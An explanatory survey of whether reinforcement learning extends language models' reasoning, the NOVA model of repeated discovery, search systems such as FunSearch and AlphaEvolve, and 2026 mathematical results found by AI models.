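According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, NVIDIA's paper *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling. In a companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the team trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 tasks, including maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 percent on maths and by 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

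These gains are large, but they don't prove that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, because pass@1 also rises when a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know which skills a model has before training begins.

### Composing skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to apply several string-transforming functions individually, without showing it examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another. Afterward, the model could chain more functions than it had in training, and the skill carried over to a different task if the model knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these gains.

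*OMEGA*, by contrast, found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took a model from chains of two calculations to chains of three to five, but only if its earlier training had included some chains. Without them, the model didn't improve, even though it could do each individual step.

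Qu's experiments, published in November 2026, explain much of this disagreement. They use two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41907 becomes 19074. The other adds three to the first digit, so 19074 becomes 49074. Qu taught three small models both operations, and they learned to perform them almost perfectly. But when tested on sequences that mixed the two, none of the models solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning didn't help two of the models, but after it the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48 percent of the problems on the first attempt.

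According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, so training had some correct answers to reinforce. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

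Showing a model a few worked examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning had a similar effect. For Qwen3-1.7B, which already knew both operations, the results were:

| Worked examples | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

With 100 examples, training greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts (pass@64), so it did more than make the model more consistent. With 300, pass@64 had little room to improve, and training mostly made the model more consistent. The same algorithm can therefore have either effect, depending on what the model can do when training starts. But these are toy tasks and small models, and Qu has not yet tested the idea on ordinary maths or programming.

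The rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues gives the clearest case of a trained model going beyond what its base model could do. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. However, the researchers made the problems hard by limiting answers to 256 tokens, too few to write out the solution one rule at a time. The base model might have solved some of them with more room. The trained model gained valid shortcuts that can fairly be called new, but they led to answers that longer methods could also reach.

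### The newest results

Studies from 2026 found the crossover again in newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard training lost 6.3 percent of the problems the base model could solve but newly solved 5.4 percent, for a net loss. Some of these apparent gains and losses will be due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a problem may succeed in one set of attempts and fail in the next.

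Much of what short training adds seems to be within the untrained model's reach already. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study concludes that longer training can also bring modest real improvements in reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model wrote its own answers, but the trained model's choice of token was substituted wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4 percent of the time. This combination recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. It also solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), so training had helped with a few decisions and needlessly reduced variety elsewhere.

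Other studies find that training expands what a model can solve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models were first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, as is usual practice, reinforcement learning mostly improved pass@1. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent's best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen.

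But sixteen attempts are few, and in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model often needed hundreds to catch up. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a problem as new knowledge if the trained model solves it and the base model completes eight answers and gets them all wrong. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43 percent of the time. The study still finds that reinforcement learning rarely extends what a model can solve.

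On ordinary maths problems, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It can also extend the range of problems a model can solve when the model has the component skills and occasionally combines them.

The distinction matters less for discovery than the debate suggests. Even if training only makes existing outputs more frequent, a modest improvement at each step of a long proof can turn a hopeless search into one that takes little compute, as it did with the 40-character string.

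### The NOVA model of repeated discovery

All these experiments use problems with known answers. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, ask mathematically what happens when a model looks for unknown ones and trains on what it finds. In their model, a system repeats four steps:

1. It generates a batch of N candidates.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. The system adds the accepted candidates to an archive.
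4. It retrains on the archive and starts again.

Suppose there is a finite set of valid results to find, and the archive contains no errors at the start. The authors prove that the system will eventually find every one of them, with probability 1, if four conditions hold:

- The system never loses a valid result once it has found it.
- Each undiscovered result keeps getting a real chance to appear. Precisely, if you add up its chance of appearing in each round, the total must grow without limit for as long as it remains undiscovered.
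- When a valid result does appear, the verifier accepts it with at least some fixed probability above zero.
- The verifier never accepts an invalid candidate.

The condition about chances is the least obvious. If the system has a 1 percent chance of finding a result in every round, it will find it eventually. If the chance starts at 10 percent but halves every round, the chances for all rounds add up to no more than 20 percent, and the system has about an 81 percent chance of never finding the result, even if it runs forever.

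The theorem does not cover speed, and it requires every valid result to be in the model's support. If retraining never adds anything to the support, the system can't discover anything that was outside it at the start. Language models give almost everything some probability, so the paper applies this limit to effective support.

### How early successes crowd out the rest

Retraining can make chances shrink in just this way. In the simplest version of NOVA, the update is

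Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x) × e^(η sₜ(x)) / Zₜ

Here Qₜ(x) is the probability that the model generates candidate x in round t. The score sₜ(x) is 1 if x is in the archive and 0 otherwise. The parameter η sets how strongly the model learns from the archive, and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two valid proofs are equally likely at first and the system happens to find proof A before proof B, each round of retraining with η = 0.5 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After twenty rounds, A is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as B. Nothing reverses this, so B's probability keeps shrinking exponentially. The paper proves that the system may then never find B, although it could have at the start.

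This can happen even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Both proofs are correct, and the problem arises because the system learns to repeat its successes.

### Anchoring

The remedy in NOVA is to pull the model back towards a fixed base distribution B in every round. B could represent the original pretrained model, for example, or continued training on the original data. The update becomes

Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x)^ρ × B(x)^(1−ρ) × e^(γ sₜ(x)) / Zₜ

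where ρ = 1/(1 + λ), γ = η/(1 + λ), and λ is the strength of the anchor. Since ρ is less than 1, each round shrinks the advantage left over from earlier rounds before adding a new one. The advantage therefore levels off instead of growing forever.

If the model starts at B and scores lie between 0 and 1, the odds between any two candidates can change by at most a factor of e^(η/λ) from their starting value. With η and λ both at 0.5, that limit is about 2.7. In the version without an anchor, the factor reached 22,000 and was still rising. Weakening the anchor by lowering λ to 0.1 raises the limit to about 148. Every candidate that B can produce therefore keeps a minimum probability, which satisfies the condition about chances.

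Anchoring doesn't add candidates to the support, because the update multiplies probabilities. If B gives a candidate probability zero, the product is zero whatever the other terms are. The result is similar in practice for a language model if the anchor gives a proof a probability of one in 10^50, because nobody will ever see the model produce that proof.

To reach further, a system needs something else, such as random changes to candidates, ways of combining them, or help from people. A mathematician can make a whole family of proofs more likely by suggesting a technique. NOVA treats the benefits of different kinds of human help as multiplying together. If a hint makes new valid candidates ten times as likely and expert review doubles the share of them that the system accepts, the rate of discovery rises twentyfold, as long as discoveries are rare enough that duplicates don't matter.

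### The cost of further discoveries

Even an anchored system slows down, because it finds the likely results first and then keeps repeating them. NOVA's cost law assumes that the frequencies of the system's valid results follow a power law, with the j-th most common result appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1.

After S valid outputs, the j-th result will have appeared about S/j^α times, ignoring a constant factor. The system has probably found the results for which this number is at least 1, those up to about j = S^(1/α). The number of distinct discoveries D therefore grows like S^(1/α), so D discoveries require on the order of D^α valid outputs. The compute required grows at the same rate if the share of outputs that are valid and accepted doesn't fall towards zero.

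With α = 1.5, making ten times as many discoveries takes about 32 times the budget, and doubling the budget yields only about 59 percent more discoveries. With α = 2, making ten times as many takes 100 times the budget.

The paper suggests values of α from about 2 for elementary maths down to 1.05 for open problems, but stresses that these are placeholders, not measurements. Open problems can have the lowest value even if each takes vast resources to solve, because α describes how quickly the resources needed rise as discoveries accumulate, not how much the first discovery takes. The hundredth open problem might need little more than the tenth.

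### Where real systems differ

Real systems most obviously break the condition about the verifier. A proof checker can meet it for a correctly stated theorem, but most laboratory tests sometimes accept wrong answers. NOVA shows that these errors do more damage as real discoveries become rarer.

In a real system, an archive on disk can keep every result, but the model itself can still lose abilities. In *Flat-RLVR*, training left the model unable to solve 6.3 percent of the problems it could solve before.

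Developers do use anchors, usually as a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, but the anchor often moves. In *Scaling Up RL*, the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, because a fixed one was holding back progress. NOVA's guarantee no longer applies once the anchor can move. It is also unclear whether a fixed anchor helps much in practice. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell well below the result without it. NOVA would suggest the opposite, although Yue and colleagues tried only one strength of penalty. NOVA acknowledges that its equations describe probabilities directly and leave out how a neural network learns.

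NOVA's biggest simplification is to treat discoveries as separate items drawn from a fixed list. Real results build on one another. A new lemma can make several theorems easier to prove, and the shortcuts in the rewriting experiment helped the model solve many later problems. Where this happens often, the next discovery could become easier instead of harder.

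## How do systems that pair a model with an automatic evaluator work?

NOVA describes a loop of generating, checking, storing and retraining. Most real systems skip the retraining. They store the candidates that scored well, show some of them to the model and ask for something better. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from December 2023, works this way, and later systems kept much of its design, though its model is long out of date. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, presented it as the first use of a language model to make a new discovery on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics.

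### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns the problem of finding the largest cap set, which is a set of points on a grid with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, their second coordinates do too, and so on for all n coordinates.

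In one dimension the only points are 0, 1 and 2. They add up to 3, so a cap set can contain at most two of them. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Any fifth point would complete a line, as (2,2) does with (0,0) and (1,1).

The maximum is 9 in three dimensions and 112 in six, and in 2023 it was unknown for seven or more. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of the search space there at around 3^1600, or about 10^763, which is too large to search exhaustively.

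### One cycle of FunSearch

People supply the code for an evaluator, which checks that a set is valid and counts its points, and for a skeleton, which builds the set. The skeleton starts with no points and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model rewrites only the short function that assigns the priorities.

The first version of the function gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order, it selects exactly the 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. That gives 4 points in two dimensions, which is the maximum, 8 in three dimensions, which is one short of the maximum, and 256 in eight dimensions.

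Each cycle tries to improve on the functions found so far:

1. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts the two priority functions into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the heading of an empty version 2.
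3. The model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points. FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
5. FunSearch stores the new function and its score on the same island, where a later cycle may draw it.

Putting two versions in the prompt worked better than one, because the model can pick up patterns across them, but adding more brought little further benefit. The islands guard against the problem in NOVA where an early success crowds out the alternatives. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

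### What FunSearch found

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. It used about a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, a success takes 35 runs on average, and about 100 runs are needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one. The winning function was short enough to read, and the researchers used it to work out an explicit construction by hand.

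FunSearch and the researchers using it both contributed to a related result. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly as C^n, and mathematicians want to know the value of C. The best lower bound for C was 2.2180, and FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program it had produced and noticed that the program treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the construction unchanged. They restricted the search to constructions with this kind of symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than 80 percent of the gain therefore came after people had read the first result and narrowed the search. The best upper bound was 2.756, so the true value remained very uncertain.

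FunSearch also improved a practical rule for bin packing, which means fitting items of different sizes, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. On tests with 100,000 items, a standard rule called best fit used 3.79 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03 percent more. Best fit always chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule does this only when the item will nearly fill the bin, which avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

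Romera-Paredes and colleagues described the model in FunSearch as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas", and found that the exact choice of model made little difference. They said FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a graded score and a small piece of code that can be improved separately. They put theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to give an unfinished proof a useful score.

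### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a successor that relaxes several of these limits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
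| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Model | Small | The strongest available |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The user marks the parts of a program that may change. The model receives earlier programs with their scores and replies with edits, each containing a passage to find and its replacement. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast model, Gemini Flash, supplies many ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, supplies better ones. The system tests candidates with quick checks first, so it can run the tests that need more computation only on promising ones. Using several scores often helped even when only one of them mattered. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures give the model more varied examples to build on.

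For mathematics, the biggest change from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve was that the model usually writes a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than one that builds it directly. The program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. A single call to the model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Early programs tend to make large changes to the object, and later ones fine-tune it.

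On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice. In eleven dimensions, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, beating the previous record of 592. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and it cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 percent.

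Some of the mathematical records were soon broken, including those for three problems. The first is to find how low the peak of the probability density can be for the sum of two random numbers drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length one half. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2, and mathematicians once conjectured that the minimum was π/2, about 1.571. The second is to find how flat the density of the sum can be, on a scale where 1 is perfectly flat. The third, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two halves so that no single difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs too often.

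The last column of the table gives October 2026 results from *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), whose system lets the model direct its own search.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | AgentDiscover, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50274 |
| Flattest sum (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.96275 |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.38077 |

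On the problem in the second row, two mathematicians, Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li, reached 0.9016 with ordinary gradient-based optimisation soon after AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962. A team using AlphaEvolve saw their result and ran the system for longer. It also arrived at gradient-based methods and reached 0.961. Standard techniques could therefore have matched the May 2025 record, and the earlier record of 0.8892 may have stood partly because few people had tried to beat it.

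Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see what each contributed. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when the model always started from the original program, saw no background on the problem, or could change only one function, or when the team used a single small model. The first two changes also worsened results on the sphere problem. The tests covered two problems, with three runs each. They are good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but they don't show which way of choosing those programs is best.

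### A test on 67 problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including Terence Tao, took the flatness record to 0.961 in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. In the same study, they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported every problem, even those they had tried only briefly. They say AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on several and fell short on others.

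One improvement concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The goal is to make them as small as possible. On a finite grid in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a slightly smaller construction than the best one known. Deep Think, another Google system, proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so researchers checked them by hand. The four-dimensional construction was very close to one in an earlier paper, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper.

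AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements to a construction raised its score a little, because the score could then guide the search. In one problem about touching cylinders, for instance, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched. AlphaEvolve did worse when it needed a general rule. It beat a known construction for overlapping a given number of thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. But when it had to find one rule for any number of triangles, its results for large numbers were worse than that construction until the researchers suggested the construction as a starting point. The researchers conclude that the system excels at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

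### What expert hints added

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when its user was an expert on the problem. One example is its search for a better difference basis, which is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 give every difference from 1 to 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible, and for this set it is 16/6, or about 2.67. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets.

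Another hint told AlphaEvolve what size of answer was possible but gave no method. The problem was to build a small Nikodym set, a relative of the Kakeya set, on a finite grid with q² points, where q is a square. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q of the points. Researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, which mathematicians already knew. It immediately began to find constructions of that kind and eventually matched the known size. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million. A search on an open problem can't be given this kind of hint, because nobody yet knows whether the answer it is looking for exists.

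Preparing a problem took the authors up to a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions.

### Training the model during the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model's weights stay fixed, and it does better later in a run only because its prompts contain better examples. Two newer systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, also train the model during the search, using reinforcement learning on its scored attempts at the single problem being solved. Researchers call this test-time training.

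Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* that ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a search for a record needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover therefore gives exponentially more weight to the highest-scoring attempts. With gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it lowered the peak in the problem about random sums to 1.50287, below AlphaEvolve's 1.5053 from May 2025.

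Liu and colleagues asked whether written notes could do the same job. Their system leaves the weights alone and has the model keep two sets of notes. One records practical lessons, such as which coding mistakes cause failures. The other collects ideas that raised a score, along with when to use them. Every few steps the model updates the notes, and the system chooses relevant ideas for the next prompts. These are the results with gpt-oss-120b:

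| Problem | Neither | Weight updates | Written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak (lower is better) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Flattest sum (higher is better) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |

The notes gave better results in all nine comparisons, which covered five problems, three models and both earlier systems. With an 8-billion-parameter model, they also needed about 83 to 85 percent less computation than weight updates. Combining the methods gave worse results than the notes alone on the two problems where the team tried it.

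This is good evidence that notes can replace training on problems like these at much lower cost. The evidence that notes find better answers is weaker, because the margins are tiny and Liu and colleagues took the scores for weight updates from the original papers instead of rerunning them. In two of the nine comparisons, weight updates did no better than using neither method, which suggests that some of the differences are due to luck.

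### How much does the search strategy matter?

Papers on new systems usually credit the systems' gains to a better search strategy. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested that claim with 3.1 million candidates in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 strategies on 12 combinations of model and problem, using four models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and three mathematical problems. Within each combination, every strategy had the same number of candidates per run.

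The very simple baseline asked the model for several variations of the best program so far, kept the best result and repeated. The other strategies added features one by one, such as keeping a larger pool of good programs, sometimes returning to a weaker program, or maintaining separate populations of programs, called islands. The most elaborate strategy reproduced OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve.

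No strategy was reliably better than the baseline, and the full OpenEvolve recipe came last. The strongest strategy built on the best program 80 percent of the time and on a random earlier one 20 percent of the time. Its advantage across the 12 combinations had a p-value of 0.023, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold. But when researchers test 30 strategies, one or two will pass that threshold by luck. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.678.

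Individual strategies did help with particular problems. Tree search, which also considers how well a program's descendants have done, helped with the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried choosing a strategy during the run. They started 12 runs with various strategies and cut them to five, then two, then one as the scores came in. This took as much computation as five complete runs and raised the average score from the baseline's 84.35 percent to 85.75 percent.

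The choice of model made a far bigger difference. On the Heilbronn problem, the baseline averaged 24.5 percent with the 3-billion-parameter model and 91.3 percent with a 20-billion-parameter one, even with a fifth as many candidates.

These results are consistent with AlphaEvolve's tests, because even the simple baseline builds on its best earlier program. Feedback from the evaluator is essential, but an elaborate rule for choosing which programs to build on seems to add little. But these runs were short, with 160 to 1,600 candidates each, compared with about a million samples for FunSearch. Islands are meant to keep a long search from getting stuck, so they may help more in longer runs. Each strategy also had only five runs per combination, too few to detect a small advantage.

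### Letting the model direct the search

If no fixed strategy is best, the model could choose its strategy as it goes. In AgentDiscover, a coding agent reads the results so far, runs its own experiments and decides what to try next. A database stores every idea and candidate, and the agent can query it, for example to find the best candidate based on each idea. A separate server scores the candidates, so the agent can't tamper with the evaluator.

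Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with four other systems on a programming task that Anthropic once gave to job applicants. The goal is to write code that runs in as few processor cycles as possible. All five systems used Claude Opus 5. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles with $25 of model use, while the best of the others reached 1,098 with up to $118. On eleven further tasks, with an older Claude model, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for the best on four. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the original human competitors.

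Each result in the main comparisons comes from a single run, and Gupta and colleagues' results show how easily luck can look like a better method. The lead on the cycle-counting task is large, but several of the other margins are small enough that luck might explain them. The model's training data may also have included solutions to past contests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues haven't yet analysed which strategies the agent chose, so it isn't clear whether it searches in new ways or just picks sensibly among familiar ones.

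### What small models can do

A cheap model can do well when paired with a good evaluator. On the problem of the lowest peak, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per word read and 30 times less per word written. The cheap model needed only about twice as many calls, so it was cheaper overall, and beating the published record cost a few dollars. Including some calls to a cheap model sometimes gave better results than using only expensive ones, perhaps because its ideas were more varied. But the cheap model never found the most elaborate Nikodym sets.

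*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a model with only 4 billion parameters to design loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. These were meant to make a language model forget specified data without damaging its other abilities. On one benchmark, the best formula scored 0.65 for remaining usefulness, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier method, and it also made the model forget more thoroughly. However, some formulas that the small model wrote before any evolutionary search were already competitive with published ones, so the search accounts for only part of the result.

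*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on 5 of 9 problems, and that models with downloadable weights offered good quality for their cost.

Ha, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecEvo* that replacing a leading model with a small one often made existing search systems much worse. They had small models write most of the candidates and used GPT-5 only occasionally, to combine good ideas or suggest a new direction when progress stalled. Across 176 tasks, this approach matched or beat systems that relied on leading models, at up to 80 percent lower cost.

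### Trial and error inside a single attempt

Some trial and error happens without an outside system. A reasoning model, such as GPT-5.2, which helped solve Erdős problem 728, writes out its working at length before it answers. As it does so, it can try an approach, spot a mistake, go back and try something else.

This internal search can work even when the evaluator gives no partial credit, as with a proof checker, because the model can detect that an argument fails in one case and fix the argument. Proofs were outside FunSearch's scope because they lacked a graded score. Reasoning models partly make up for this by evaluating unfinished work themselves.

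Language models' judgement is unreliable, as the many flawed answers to Erdős problems in Feng and colleagues' study showed. An external evaluator applies the same test however convincing the reasoning sounds, but it can still accept wrong answers if people wrote the test badly.

Attempts within one passage also influence each other, whereas the formula for pass@k assumes they are independent. A model that tries twenty approaches in a row has read the first nineteen before it writes the twentieth. This helps if the model learns from its mistakes, but hurts if it keeps returning to a bad idea. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that long-running agents do become anchored to their earlier reasoning.

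Long attempts by an agent are also expensive, because the agent rereads everything so far at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent processes about 5 million tokens. Over ten separate sessions of ten steps each, it would process about 550,000. Developers pay less for text the model has recently processed, but each step still costs more than the one before.

AgentDiscover combines the two kinds of search. The agent reasons and experiments within a session, the server scores what it submits, and a new session starts with the database but without the old reasoning. When a search had gone more than five candidates without progress, starting a new session raised both the chance of an improvement and its average size, though this wasn't a controlled comparison because the agent often decided when to stop. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did run a controlled test of written advice,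 in which they copied a search partway through. In the copy, a second model studied the earlier sessions and wrote advice for the next one, while the original continued without advice. In 15 trials, the search beat its previous best score within two candidates 73 percent of the time with the advice and 33 percent of the time without it.

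## What have language models discovered in mathematics and computer science?

The biggest results of 2026 were proofs, and general-purpose reasoning models found most of them without a separate search program such as AlphaEvolve. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* treats this as the main technical surprise of the unit distance result in May, because earlier discoveries had used more complex combinations of models and mathematical software.

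### First Proof

In February 2026, entrants to the First Proof challenge had a week to use their models to solve ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judges at least five of the proofs very likely to be correct. It had also expected its proof for problem 2 to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

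OpenAI's researchers sometimes helped by telling the model to retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

These were rediscoveries, but people outside the company had chosen the problems. For most of the results that followed, the developers chose.

### The unit distance conjecture

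If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

In 1946 Erdős found a better way to use the grid. If you shrink it until one unit equals five grid steps, most points in a large grid have twelve partners instead of four, because you can go five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other (3² + 4² = 5²). That gives almost 6n pairs. If one unit equals √1105 steps, most points have 32 partners, which gives almost 16n pairs. Bigger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions, but the number of partners per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that for any positive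 number δ, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

On May 20 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this. The model found arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

Erdős's grid relies on number theory, because the number of directions depends on how many ways a whole number can be written as a sum of two squares. *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?* explains that the model found a more powerful structure of the same kind. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it built a grid in a higher dimension, with symmetries that put many more pairs at the same distance, and then projected that grid onto the plane. Roughly speaking, each extra dimension multiplies the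 number of points by one fixed factor and the number of directions by another, so the number of directions grows as a fixed power of the number of points. This never happens in a square grid. Mehtaab Sawhney says the result is too difficult to draw, even for a small number of points.

Nobody had found this before, although the problem had not been neglected. *A Discovery by Accident?* recounts that in April Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that Erdős problems were all easy puzzles nobody had tried. Bloom's explanation is that models often succeed by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed", and that they know a vast range of techniques. A geometer would have had to learn a lot of algebraic number theory to pursue an approach that would probably fail, whereas a model can try such an approach with little effort.

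OpenAI had not built the model for mathematics, let alone for this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and Timothy Gowers, to check the proof. Sawin soon improved the construction, and by August OpenAI had listed five papers that built on the result. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which concerns whether a set of numbers can have both few distinct sums and few distinct products.

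### Ten results for about $2,000

In July OpenAI's model proved another conjecture, about 50 years old. The company released the prompt, which included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* quotes a mathematician who says most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in enough effort.

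OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that the company released on August 1. All are on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. They include tighter limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and on how many messages an error-correcting code can distinguish, as well as the first example of a "non-sofic" group, a kind of algebraic object that nobody had known to exist.

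One of the ten concerns a set of points in which every two are joined by a line, and each line has one of k colours. With enough points, some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. The smallest number of points that guarantees such a triangle is six for two colours and 17 for three. The model proved that this number grows faster than any exponential function of k, which settled Erdős problem 183.

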